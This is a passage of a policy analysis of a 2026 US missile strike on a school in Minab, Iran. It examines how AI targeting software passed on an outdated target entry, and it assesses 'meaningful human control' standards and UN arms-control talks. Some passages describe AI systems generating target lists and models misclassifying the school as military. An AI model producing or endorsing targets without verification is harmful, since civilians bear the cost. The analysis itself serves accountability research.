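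By this standard, the decision to strike the school was inadequate whether or not software was involved. Nobody weighed the children's lives, because the file listed the site as military. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade fails the same test. Asaro also observed that precise weapons increase the duty to choose targets properly. The missiles at Minab seem to have hit where planners aimed them, so the choice of target mattered more than how the weapons performed.

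### What makes control "meaningful"

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the British non-profit Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control" and notes that ICRAC and Stop Killer Robots took it up. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 warned that having a person in the loop doesn't ensure control, because the person might press a fire button every time a light comes on and know nothing else.

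Article 36 (2016) later wrote that human control requires technology that is predictable, reliable and understandable to its users. Users also need accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings, including any civilians. Someone must make a timely judgment and, if the weapon operates for long, be able to intervene. Accountability must extend beyond the commander to the people who maintain the technology and supply the information.

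The group ties these elements to the legal term "attack". The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, and Article 36 reads this as a duty on people to judge each attack separately. If a weapon could roam a region for a month, a government might describe everything the weapon hit as one attack and make only a single judgment. A larger area or a longer time means less control, because people move around and the commander's information goes out of date.

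A Tomahawk's flight is short, but the database description of the Minab building was already about ten years out of date at launch. Knowledge of the context was therefore the element most clearly missing. Officials told Bloomberg that some users expected Maven to flag old records. If so, those users also misunderstood the system. The power to stop the attack would have made little difference, because apparently nobody who had it knew of a reason to use it.

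Other definitions are stricter or looser than this one. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026), in which a US Army lawyer argues for adopting the standard, compares several. ICRAC's 2014 version requires the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate and a quick way to abort. Hardly any long-range strike would meet that definition if it were taken literally. The Minab strike did not meet even the looser 2015 definition from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That definition requires only enough information to ensure the attack is lawful, along with proper testing and training, and does not require a way to intervene.

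The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses different wording from "meaningful human control". It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and people may exercise that judgment well before the weapon acts. The requirement covers what the design permits, so a weapon could comply even if its users never had time to think. A separate paragraph requires users to take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

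In practice, the two standards overlap a good deal. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests, controls that trained operators readily understand, and data sources that staff can audit. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request more input. Britain uses the language of both standards, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion.

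For Minab, the more important limit is that the American directive covers only weapon systems and explicitly excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons. DiNapoli concludes that no public Pentagon policy governs a program that nominates targets unless it is part of a weapon. The rules are therefore strictest for the missile, which worked as planned, and barely cover the software that helped choose its target.

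### The duty to verify already applied

The law of war doesn't have this gap, because the duty to verify targets applies however a military finds them. Just Security identifies two likely breaches at Minab. The attack hit a civilian building, which on its face violates the rule that attackers must distinguish civilian from military objects. If staff failed to take reasonable steps to verify the target, that would be a separate breach, even if they honestly believed the file.

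Attackers only have to do what is feasible, which depends on their time, resources and conditions. But the Minab building stayed in one place, and ordinary satellite pictures showed its civilian use. The law also presumes that a place civilians normally use, such as a school, is civilian if there is doubt. These points make it hard to excuse relying on a very old record.

American doctrine is more lenient towards commanders. It accepts an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful, because commanders can only act on what they know at the time. The case then depends on whether the belief was reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said analysts repeatedly warned that records had gone unreviewed for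 years, but leaders found the state of the database acceptable. If he is right, officers who knew this could not reasonably assume that an entry was current just because it was in the database.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so the United States could be responsible for a breach, and owe reparation, even if no individual were guilty of a crime. It must also investigate credible allegations, a duty that Just Security traces to customary law and the Pentagon's own rules. The UN mission addressed state responsibility when it found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

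Woodcock and Dorsey give a good reason for adding a new rule even if the strike was already unlawful. What counts as "feasible" or "reasonable" depends partly on how militaries normally work. Once commanders are used to approving hundreds of AI-assisted targets a day, a ten-minute check may start to look infeasible, and lawyers may excuse mistakes that the pace made likely. A rule that set a fixed minimum would not weaken as normal practice changed. It would also be easier to enforce, because an investigator can establish that a picture was seven years old without arguing about whether the military could have obtained a newer one.

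But the revalidation rule was such a fixed minimum. It was probably strict enough to have sent somebody back to the Minab file, and the former analyst says the agency didn't follow it. Another rule like it could fail in the same way. It would be more likely to work if the software enforced it, for instance by keeping an expired entry off a strike list until somebody had recorded a new review of the site.

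### Whether a mistaken commander committed a crime

Attackers can break the law of war by mistake, but a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects intentionally. Just Security interprets this to mean that even gross negligence is not enough, so a planner who really thought the school was a military building would not be guilty. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts much of its substance as customary law.

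Marta Bo of the Asser Institute agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but she thinks a gross failure can serve as evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so plain that the people responsible could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians. That conclusion went further than the evidence available when she wrote in March. The failure to ask for a new picture doesn't show whether an officer was indifferent to civilians or simply trusted the file.

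Later reporting gave her argument more support. If CNN's sources are right about the bypassed warnings, senior officers knowingly accepted that some entries might be wrong. But accepting that risk across thousands of entries is different from knowing about a school in Minab. A charge of command responsibility, under which commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates, would face the same difficulty. According to Just Security, it would require something like a specific warning that the building's classification was wrong, and no report describes commanders receiving one.

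Dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, is a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently failed to perform it. They wouldn't need to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But the charge covers only service members, which excludes civilian intelligence analysts and Palantir's staff. Prosecutors would also have to tie the failure to a particular person, and many people handled the Minab file over many years.

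Asaro warned in 2012 that autonomous weapons could shield commanders from blame. A long chain of databases, agencies and reviewers can also do this without an autonomous weapon. Holding whoever supplies the information accountable, as Article 36 suggests, would help, but the Minab entry stayed wrong even though an agency was already responsible for it.

### How many minutes each target could get

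Critics warned at a Washington hearing in September 2026 that AI targeting may be too fast for people to check (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours early in the campaign, which allows a rough estimate of the time available for checking.

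Nobody has published the number of reviewers, so the estimate uses three known team sizes instead. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had ten people before the cuts and one after them, and the Army's Maven exercises had 20. Ten people working 12-hour shifts for four days would work a total of 28,800 minutes, an average of just under six minutes for each of 5,000 targets.

| People checking | During the four days | In the four weeks before | Over a peacetime year |
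|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 seconds | 4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| 20 | 12 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | 8 hours |

The table is based on the assumptions that one person checks each target once, reviewers do no other work, and all 5,000 targets are known beforehand. The first two periods are calculated using 12-hour days with no days off, and the year using 250 eight-hour days. Many of the real targets must have been mobile or identified only during the fighting, so reviewers working before the war would have had fewer places to check and more time for each.

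But one target can contain many buildings, and the strikes at Minab hit the school and 12 other structures. If the whole site counted as one target, six minutes would allow less than half a minute per building, and 40 minutes would allow about three. Someone might be able to notice a football pitch and search for the name of a school in three minutes, but probably not in half a minute.

The time available to check each target depends far more on when the check happens than on how fast the software is. Even the one remaining member of the civilian-harm team could have spent 24 minutes on each target by working through the list over a year, though a second list would have taken another year. The pace matters more for targets that staff find during a war, when reviewers may have very little time for each. The best-known example is the reported 20-second approvals in Gaza, although The Cove says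 the Israeli military rejects the figures.

### Six rules and three kinds of mistake

The table applies six of the specific rules that people propose under the heading of "meaningful human control" to three ways a school could end up as a target, because the term itself is too general to test on a particular strike. The officials' accounts of Minab fit the middle column best.

| Rule | People use an old entry | Software passes on an old entry | Software classifies the school as military |
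|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve | No help | No help | Helps if the person studies the picture |
| Minimum review time | Helps if the reviewer looks beyond the file | Helps if the reviewer looks beyond the file | Probably helps |
| Age limit on data | Probably prevents the strike | Probably prevents it, and software can enforce the limit | No help if the pictures are recent |
| Check against schools and other protected sites | Probably prevents it | Probably prevents it | Probably prevents it |
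| Ban on AI-made target lists | No help | Uncertain | Prevents it |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | No help | No help | No help if a person approves |

Human approval is least likely to catch an error in an old entry, because the approver reads the same wrong description as everyone else. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that decision-support systems make this worse by turning scattered data into a finished target profile, so the operator never sees the context needed for a legal judgment. That fairly describes the danger when software does the classifying, but at Minab people had written the misleading summary years earlier.

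A minimum review time would work partly by limiting the number of strikes. If every target needed ten minutes, ten people could check 2,880 targets in four days instead of 5,000. Commanders would have to add staff, start earlier or strike fewer places, and any of these could have helped. But reviewers who spent the extra time on the same wrong file would only read it more carefully. The Cove suggests a better use of the time, a short script in which the lawyer asks whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI" and where the data came from. For Minab, the lawyer would have had to ask for evidence independent of the target file, because evidence independent of Maven could still have come from the same old entry.

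An age limit would address the fault most directly, but it should run from the last time somebody established what the building was being used for. Staff had reviewed the Minab entry several times and left it unchanged, so a limit based on the last review date might have treated the record as fresh. Under a three-year limit, pictures from about 2019 would have expired well before the war. Bo thinks that software like Maven can already flag the age of data, and that failing to set it up to do so would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Palantir's later additions make it doubtful that CENTCOM had a fully working version of this feature in February.

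New pictures don't prevent a mistake if the software or the analyst misreads them. In the Vals AI tests, models marked the school as a target in pictures from 2024 and 2025. A separate check against protected sites therefore looks like the strongest safeguard, because it compares coordinates with maps, school directories and websites, and nobody has to recognise a school from above. The Minab school had a website and a directory entry, and Just Security notes that public mapping data also reflected the building's civilian use.

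The search would have to go beyond the existing no-strike list. It would produce false alarms and miss unmapped schools, and an enemy could register a barracks as a school. A match should therefore stop the strike until a person has resolved it, but should not give the place permanent immunity. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) proposes a similar interface that would make users check other sources for nearby civilians before they could approve an attack.

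A ban on AI-made lists would clearly prevent the third kind of mistake. For Minab, its effect would depend on what counts as making a list. If the ban covered ranking and recommending, planners would have had to choose the first day's targets without Maven. They might have picked fewer places, or they might have taken the same compound from the same database. Such a ban could also rule out many targets. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's xAI, generated 2,000 of the 5,000 early targets. A military that lost that many targets might be more careful with the rest, but it would also lose any software that found errors while compiling the list.

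A ban on autonomous weapons, the campaign's best-known demand, would not have stopped the strike under the usual definition of such weapons. Asaro used a wider definition in 2012. In a footnote, he said that an autonomous weapon system may consist of separate parts, such as a surveillance drone, a computer that chooses targets and a guided missile fired from elsewhere. He also counted any system that can select targets and start an attack without "the deliberate and specific consideration of humans". If approval at CENTCOM had been purely automatic, Maven, the approving officer and the Tomahawk might together have met that description. This may be part of what he meant when he reportedly called the target list unsupervised. But evidence that human approval was hurried falls well short of showing that it was automatic, and a treaty that counted every careless approval as autonomy would be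 very hard to apply.

The checks most likely to have saved the school are a limit on the age of target data and a comparison with protected sites, and both would work in a military without AI. Campaigners can fairly reply that these checks are part of meaningful human control, since Article 36 has asked for accurate information about the context since 2016. Meaningful human control would probably have prevented the strike if it had required commanders to obtain that information before each attack, but requiring only a person's approval would not have.

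### Vagueness, coverage and control in advance

Much then depends on the word "meaningful", which critics have always found vague. Holland Michel points out that "meaningful" control can mean a person pulling the trigger to one government and an engineer's work years earlier to another. He suggests "mindful" control instead, which requires the user to be present, attentive and aware of their own biases. This usefully describes a good reviewer, but investigators would find it even harder to prove. Even an attentive officer with the Minab file might have approved the strike. Holland Michel's idea of an interface with a compulsory check is better than his change of wording.

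Article 36 replies that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agree on the details, and that "meaningful" was always meant to start that discussion. DiNapoli adds that law often relies on open standards. The law of war requires "all feasible precautions", and negligence law compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because civil courts have clarified the reasonable-person standard by deciding many cases in public, while decisions about targets are mostly secret and rarely reach a court. A vague standard for those decisions could stay vague for decades, so a treaty would need some concrete minimum rules alongside the general phrase.

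The objection that people approved the Minab strike has less force because both Asaro and Article 36 had said long before it that approval alone is not enough. But if campaigners call control meaningful only when a strike turns out well, no military can know in advance whether it complies. Investigators have to be able to apply the test without knowing the result, for example by checking whether the approver had a recent picture of the target, enough time and a real chance to refuse. As far as the public evidence shows, the Minab strike would fail this test because the approver did not have a recent picture.

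Even a precise standard would not help in cases like Minab if it applied only to autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement about what that term covers, and on most readings it doesn't cover Maven. The campaign's proposals may be broader than their name suggests. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic describes a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force and ban weapons that operate without it. The general requirement could cover how people choose targets for an ordinary missile, but the ban could not, so a treaty with only the ban would not address what went wrong in Minab.

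According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the US Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless it incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would apply the Pentagon's phrase to decision support, but the draft doesn't explain what that judgment requires, so an officer who approved an outdated target after a quick look might still comply.

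DiNapoli argues that people can control a system by designing it, testing it and setting its limits in advance, as well as by operating or supervising it, and that less control at one stage requires more at another. His example is a defensive gun that fires at incoming shells without waiting for approval. In his view, its engineers made the important judgments when they defined what counts as a threat. This is convincing for a weapon with one narrow task. Article 36's point about time still applies, because a limit that was safe when someone set it may become unsafe when the surroundings change.

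At Minab, people had set nearly everything in advance, including the building, the aim point and the weapon. DiNapoli calls control meaningful when a person can "understand and shape" what a system does. The planners shaped the result almost exactly but did not understand what they were hitting. Advance limits on the data might have corrected that. If officials had decided in peacetime that no target could go forward based on a picture more than three years old, the planners would have had to look at the compound again before using the entry, whether it came from Maven or from paper.

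## How campaigners used Minab to press for new rules

Campaigners talked to reporters about Minab within days of the strike, but they rarely mentioned the school in the documents they gave governments in 2026. Most of those documents concern autonomous weapons or military AI in general, and their examples tend to be Gaza or the war in Iran as a whole. The clearest exceptions were Asaro's remarks about the strike and the Lemkin Institute's April statement, both made outside the negotiations.

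### The talks that opened two days after the strike

The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons met in Geneva from 2 to 6 March. Its members had spent two years drafting elements of a possible agreement and had two sessions left to finish them before the CCW's review conference in November.

Before the work began, the Russian delegate agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if non-governmental organisations kept to their expertise and spoke "without making any accusations against States Parties", according to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). If anybody ignored this condition, the delegate said, the group would have to reconsider the rules. No state objected. Russia had obtained the same arrangement in 2024 and 2025, so Minab was not the reason for it. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also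 discouraged general statements and asked delegations to avoid political remarks unrelated to the draft.

An organisation that used that room to blame the United States for the school strike would therefore have put the campaigners' right to speak at risk. When Jennifer Menninger spoke for the coalition on 4 March, she kept to the draft. In her statement, Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), she welcomed wording that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and asked states to keep everything in the text that supported meaningful human control and to build a treaty on it. She mentioned neither Iran nor Minab. Speaking to AFP on the sidelines of the meeting that day, Asaro asked how far people had reviewed the targets in Iran.

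Reports written for supporters were less restrained. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), which covered the week for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, included a comment that innocent people in Iran and Gaza were already suffering from "AI-enabled digital dehumanisation". But its main example was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on using Claude, and it did not mention Minab. The choice makes sense because the talks were about fully autonomous weapons, which were at issue in the dispute but not in the Minab strike.

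Varella also noted that the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations thought too weak to protect civilians. Varella linked the refusal to Washington's use of AI for targeting and its hostility to companies that set limits. The strike on the school a few days earlier had not made American diplomats more willing to accept "human control", the campaign's central phrase.

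### The Human Rights Council debate

On 27 March the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva held an urgent debate on the Minab attack.

 

The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the bombing evoked "visceral horror", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. Mohaddeseh Falahat, who lost two children in the attack, asked diplomats by video not to let the world forget it. In *UK Statement for the Urgent Debate on the Minab School, Iran*, Britain's human rights ambassador, Sanders, said her government was appalled by reports of civilian deaths in Minab and across the region.

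The debate gave little support to an argument about AI. The Geneva Centre (2026), a human rights organisation, said in its summary that outdated intelligence may have contributed to the strike, and stressed the legal obligation to verify targets. Iran's delegate denied that the strike was a mistake, arguing in the speech published by Iran's Foreign Ministry that countries with the most advanced technology and the most precise data systems could only have hit the school on purpose.

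That argument is weak, because a precise missile will hit whatever building the file describes. It also conflicts with the campaigners' case. Iran was treating American targeting systems as too good to make such an error, which is close to the "sales pitch" Asaro had complained about three weeks earlier. Iran would have seen a campaigner who blamed careless use of AI as offering the United States a partial excuse.

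### The June demands about targeting software

In June the UN held informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI more broadly. These were a better place to discuss decision-support systems than the CCW, and Human Rights Watch wrote *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) as a briefing for them. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, and for governments to be required to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force.

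The moratorium would last until states had met several conditions. Targeting systems could not use unreliable or otherwise inappropriate data. Every system would have to be under meaningful human control, at a speed and scale people can mentally cope with, and states would have to ensure that no life-and-death decision became automatic in practice. Systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

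In the briefing, Human Rights Watch argues that a military can't choose a faster way of attacking and then say it had no time for the precautions the law requires. If CNN's sources were right that commanders bypassed warnings to avoid delaying the target lists, the argument would apply to Minab whether the hurry came from the software or from the war plan.

The briefing's passage on the Iran war doesn't name the school, although Human Rights Watch had investigated the Minab strike in March. It refers to reports about Maven and Claude, and adds that some critics blamed targeting errors and civilian casualties on over-reliance on AI. This caution was reasonable, because in June officials were still mostly blaming old data in public, and Bloomberg's report about overreliance on Maven came out three months later.

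On 15 June, a wider coalition including Access Now, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and many others went further, signing a joint statement against AI in "kill chains", the steps by which a military finds, approves and attacks a target. According to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026), they want states to stop using AI tools for targeting, and companies to stop selling, servicing or exporting them. The signatories hold that AI should not recommend, prioritise or support human targeting, and that technical safeguards alone can't make it safe in present conditions. CADE's summary mentions US and Israeli operations and Gaza, but not Minab.

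The joint statement puts more pressure on companies than the moratorium does. It covers suppliers of models, cloud computing and data storage as well as the makers of targeting programs. If Palantir and Anthropic had followed it before February, both would have had to withdraw from Maven.

The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network, which has more than 200 members in over 50 countries, issued a single statement on military AI calling for both legal limits on the most dangerous uses of AI and a treaty on autonomous weapons. The network used Gaza as its example of harm from AI decision support.

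### The August appeal

On 25 August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, unrelated to Asaro's ICRAC) renewed an appeal on autonomous weapons that they had first made three years earlier. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they asked for bans and restrictions on such weapons but not a blanket ban. They warned that the world was close to letting machines target humans autonomously. The report mentions the Middle East among the background conflicts but does not mention Minab.

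That month the ICRC (2026) also argued that states can ban autonomous weapons before they come into wide use, as the CCW did with blinding laser weapons. This is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't apply easily to Maven, because militaries already depend on decision-support systems. Limits on them would mean giving up something officers use every day.

In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The rule would exclude objects such as houses, which become military objectives only through their use. Even if such a rule had covered the Minab strike, it might not have helped, because the file described the building as part of a naval base.

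| 2026 | Statement | Minab named? | What it attributes to AI | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Stop Killer Robots | No | No specific attack | Treaty on autonomous weapons |
| 11 March | Varella | No | Harm in Iran and Gaza generally | Treaty on autonomous weapons |
| June | Human Rights Watch | Not in its passage on the Iran war | Cites critics who blame over-reliance for errors | Moratorium and disclosure |
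| June | Joint statement | Not in CADE's summary | Faster and larger attacks | Halt to use and sales |
| June | Stop Killer Robots Youth Network | No | Civilian deaths in Gaza | Treaty and limits on other military AI |
| 25 August | UN and ICRC | Not in ABC News' report | A growing risk, not a specific attack | Bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons |

### A weapons treaty and limits on software

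The campaigners were asking for two things that are easy to run together.

| | Treaty on autonomous weapons | Limits on decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Ban some weapons and regulate the rest | Moratorium, or a halt to use and sales |
| Main forum in 2026 | CCW | Informal UN exchanges in June |
| Who would have to act | States, by agreement | Any state or company could act alone |
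| Would it have covered Maven's part in Minab? | Not under the usual definition | Yes under the joint statement, arguably under the moratorium |

The Minab strike supports limits on decision-support systems far more directly than limits on weapons themselves, because the best evidence about AI's role concerns Maven's recommendation of the site, not the missile.

Even the moratorium is open to dispute, because it applies to AI as the "basis" for a targeting decision. A Pentagon lawyer could say that the basis for attacking the school was a database entry written by analysts, and that Maven only put it forward. The joint statement's wording would be harder to evade, since it rules out using AI to recommend or prioritise targets. Of the moratorium's conditions, the one on unreliable data fits the case best. The original fault lay in old records, and this condition would require a military to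 deal with such records before software used them.

Campaigners connect the two demands through meaningful human control, because a decision-support system can resemble an autonomous weapon when people approve its recommendations in a hurry. Human Rights Watch worries about decisions that are automated "de facto". After the November conference, Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, included "AI in the targeting cycle" in a warning about autonomous weapons technology.

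This is persuasive as a moral argument, because a family in Minab would hardly care whether the software met the definition of an autonomous weapon. But it is risky in a negotiation, because if a delegate cites Minab in support of a ban on autonomous weapons, others can correctly reply that no such weapon hit the school. Human Rights Watch took the clearer approach by explicitly leaving autonomous weapons out of its June briefing and referring readers to its separate call for a treaty.

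### The weakened expert report

The expert group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. At the opening, Russia repeated its condition about accusations and the chair planned no general exchange of views, according to the United Nations transcript. On the last day, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, and warned that anything less would undo their progress.

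States adopted a weaker text than the draft in the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, or ethical considerations. It refers only to the law of war, where the draft had referred to international law as a whole. It also leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

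The loss of the traceability provision matters most for a case like Minab. A traceable system lets investigators reconstruct which data and decisions led to an attack. More than six months after the strike, the public still did not know how the school's entry had passed through Maven. The provision would have applied only to autonomous weapons, but campaigners could have cited it as a standard when they asked for traceability in targeting software.

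The report kept some useful points. States agreed for the first time on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, and they also agreed that complying with the law of war requires "control and human judgment". Despite its warning the day before, Human Rights Watch called the result a sufficient foundation for negotiations. It had a practical reason to say so, since without an agreed report the campaign would have had very little to take into November.

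States discussed the report the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also a machine transcript. In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Austria said a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Norway regretted losing a requirement that a person authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The ICRC's delegate said the group's mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and wanted to rule out another round of the same discussions.

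None of the states or organisations that spoke in that session mentioned Minab or Iran.

### What the reluctant states argued

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further bans or restrictions. He said autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm war does. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

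The United States took a more cooperative tone. Its delegate praised the agreed description of autonomous weapons and the paragraphs on human judgment, then listed questions that needed more time, such as how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The delegation wanted several more years of work, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe how they comply with the law. At the November conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

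India did not want rules that would hold back legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and asked for more time to deliberate. Israel supported further discussion within the CCW and stressed that the agreed elements did not settle what kind of agreement should follow. Singapore hoped for binding rules but said a premature treaty would be of little use if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out.

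Minab gives some support to the view that existing law is enough, since the duty to verify targets already applied to the strike. But an old record still led to the deaths of about 120 children, so if the law was adequate, states need to explain how they will get their forces to follow it. Russia's proposal to leave the form of human control to each government doesn't explain this.

The American offer to exchange information about practice would be a sensible way to answer it. The offer would be more convincing if the Pentagon had released its own findings on Minab. Other states would want to learn from them how a military with legal reviews, trained staff and advanced software came to fire at a school.

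### The November conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with more support for negotiations than campaigners had ever recorded. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 supporting states in September, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 members. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots' tally rose to 98 during the conference, although that figure includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement.

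The CCW decides by consensus, so the majority could not overrule states that objected. On the opening day, Reuters reported that the United States and Russia were likely to oppose negotiations (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*). Russia began by blocking the agenda.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the week. Most states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate" as a possible replacement for "negotiate", and "instrument" as one for "protocol". On Friday, participants in a closed meeting discussed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed able to explain.

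The treaty's supporters kept making concessions overnight. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They will decide later whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and any member can then block a binding one. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Arab News summarised the outcome as a commitment to develop rules by 2028, which is accurate only if "rules" can include non-binding ones.

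Thöni has a point, since the expert group will now work on an instrument instead of a list of elements. But the two years could end with a document that repeats existing law, and the states that wanted more could not prevent that inside the CCW.

It is unclear whether anyone raised Minab during the negotiations. Neither JURIST nor Løvold mentions it, and neither do the reactions they quote. Some of the bargaining took place in private, so a delegate may have raised it there. If the case had played a large part in the open debate, it would probably have appeared in at least one of these accounts.

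### Whether the case moved anyone

Varella reports that just over 40 states supported negotiations on the basis of the draft when the March talks opened, two days after the strike, and that over 70 did by the end of that week. No other week in 2026 brought a comparable rise. Despite its timing, the rise may not show that Minab changed minds.

But a group of African states accounted for part of the increase, and a group that size is unlikely to have agreed on a new position over one weekend because of a strike whose cause was still disputed. Varella doesn't connect the rise with Minab either. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) still counted over 70 states, and the September figure was 76, so at most a handful joined during the six months when the public learned most about the school. The later figure of 98 is hard to compare with these because it covered a broader category.

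The states that opposed a treaty did not change their positions much. Russia told the September meeting that its position was unchanged. The United States accepted the phrase "control and human judgment", after rejecting "human control" in March. The word order looks like a compromise, since "human" describes the judgment and not the control. This was a real concession, but nothing in the record links it to Minab, and two months later the United States still opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

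In March, Iran insisted that the attack was deliberate. By late November, its UN envoy was warning against weaponised AI and demanding accountability and reparations from the United States, according to Press TV's *Iran warns against weaponization of AI, demands accountability and reparations* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a state can use AI in a deliberate attack. Still, Iran had found the AI argument useful, though it would have wanted accountability and reparations without it.

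The case may have had more effect on how campaigners and humanitarian organisations talk. Van Rooijen's reference to the targeting cycle is one example. Another is the title of ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric's speech to the Security Council on 24 November, which said that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC 2026). That wording is broad enough to include a program like Maven. But the discussion had already moved in this direction because of Gaza, where Human Rights Watch had documented four Israeli digital tools, so Minab can account for only part of the change.

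On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, repeated the main demand for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW, as governments did with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. South Africa had warned in September that this would divide the effort, and Singapore's objection would fully apply. A treaty written without US consent could include strict rules on targeting software, but it would probably not bind the military that struck the school.
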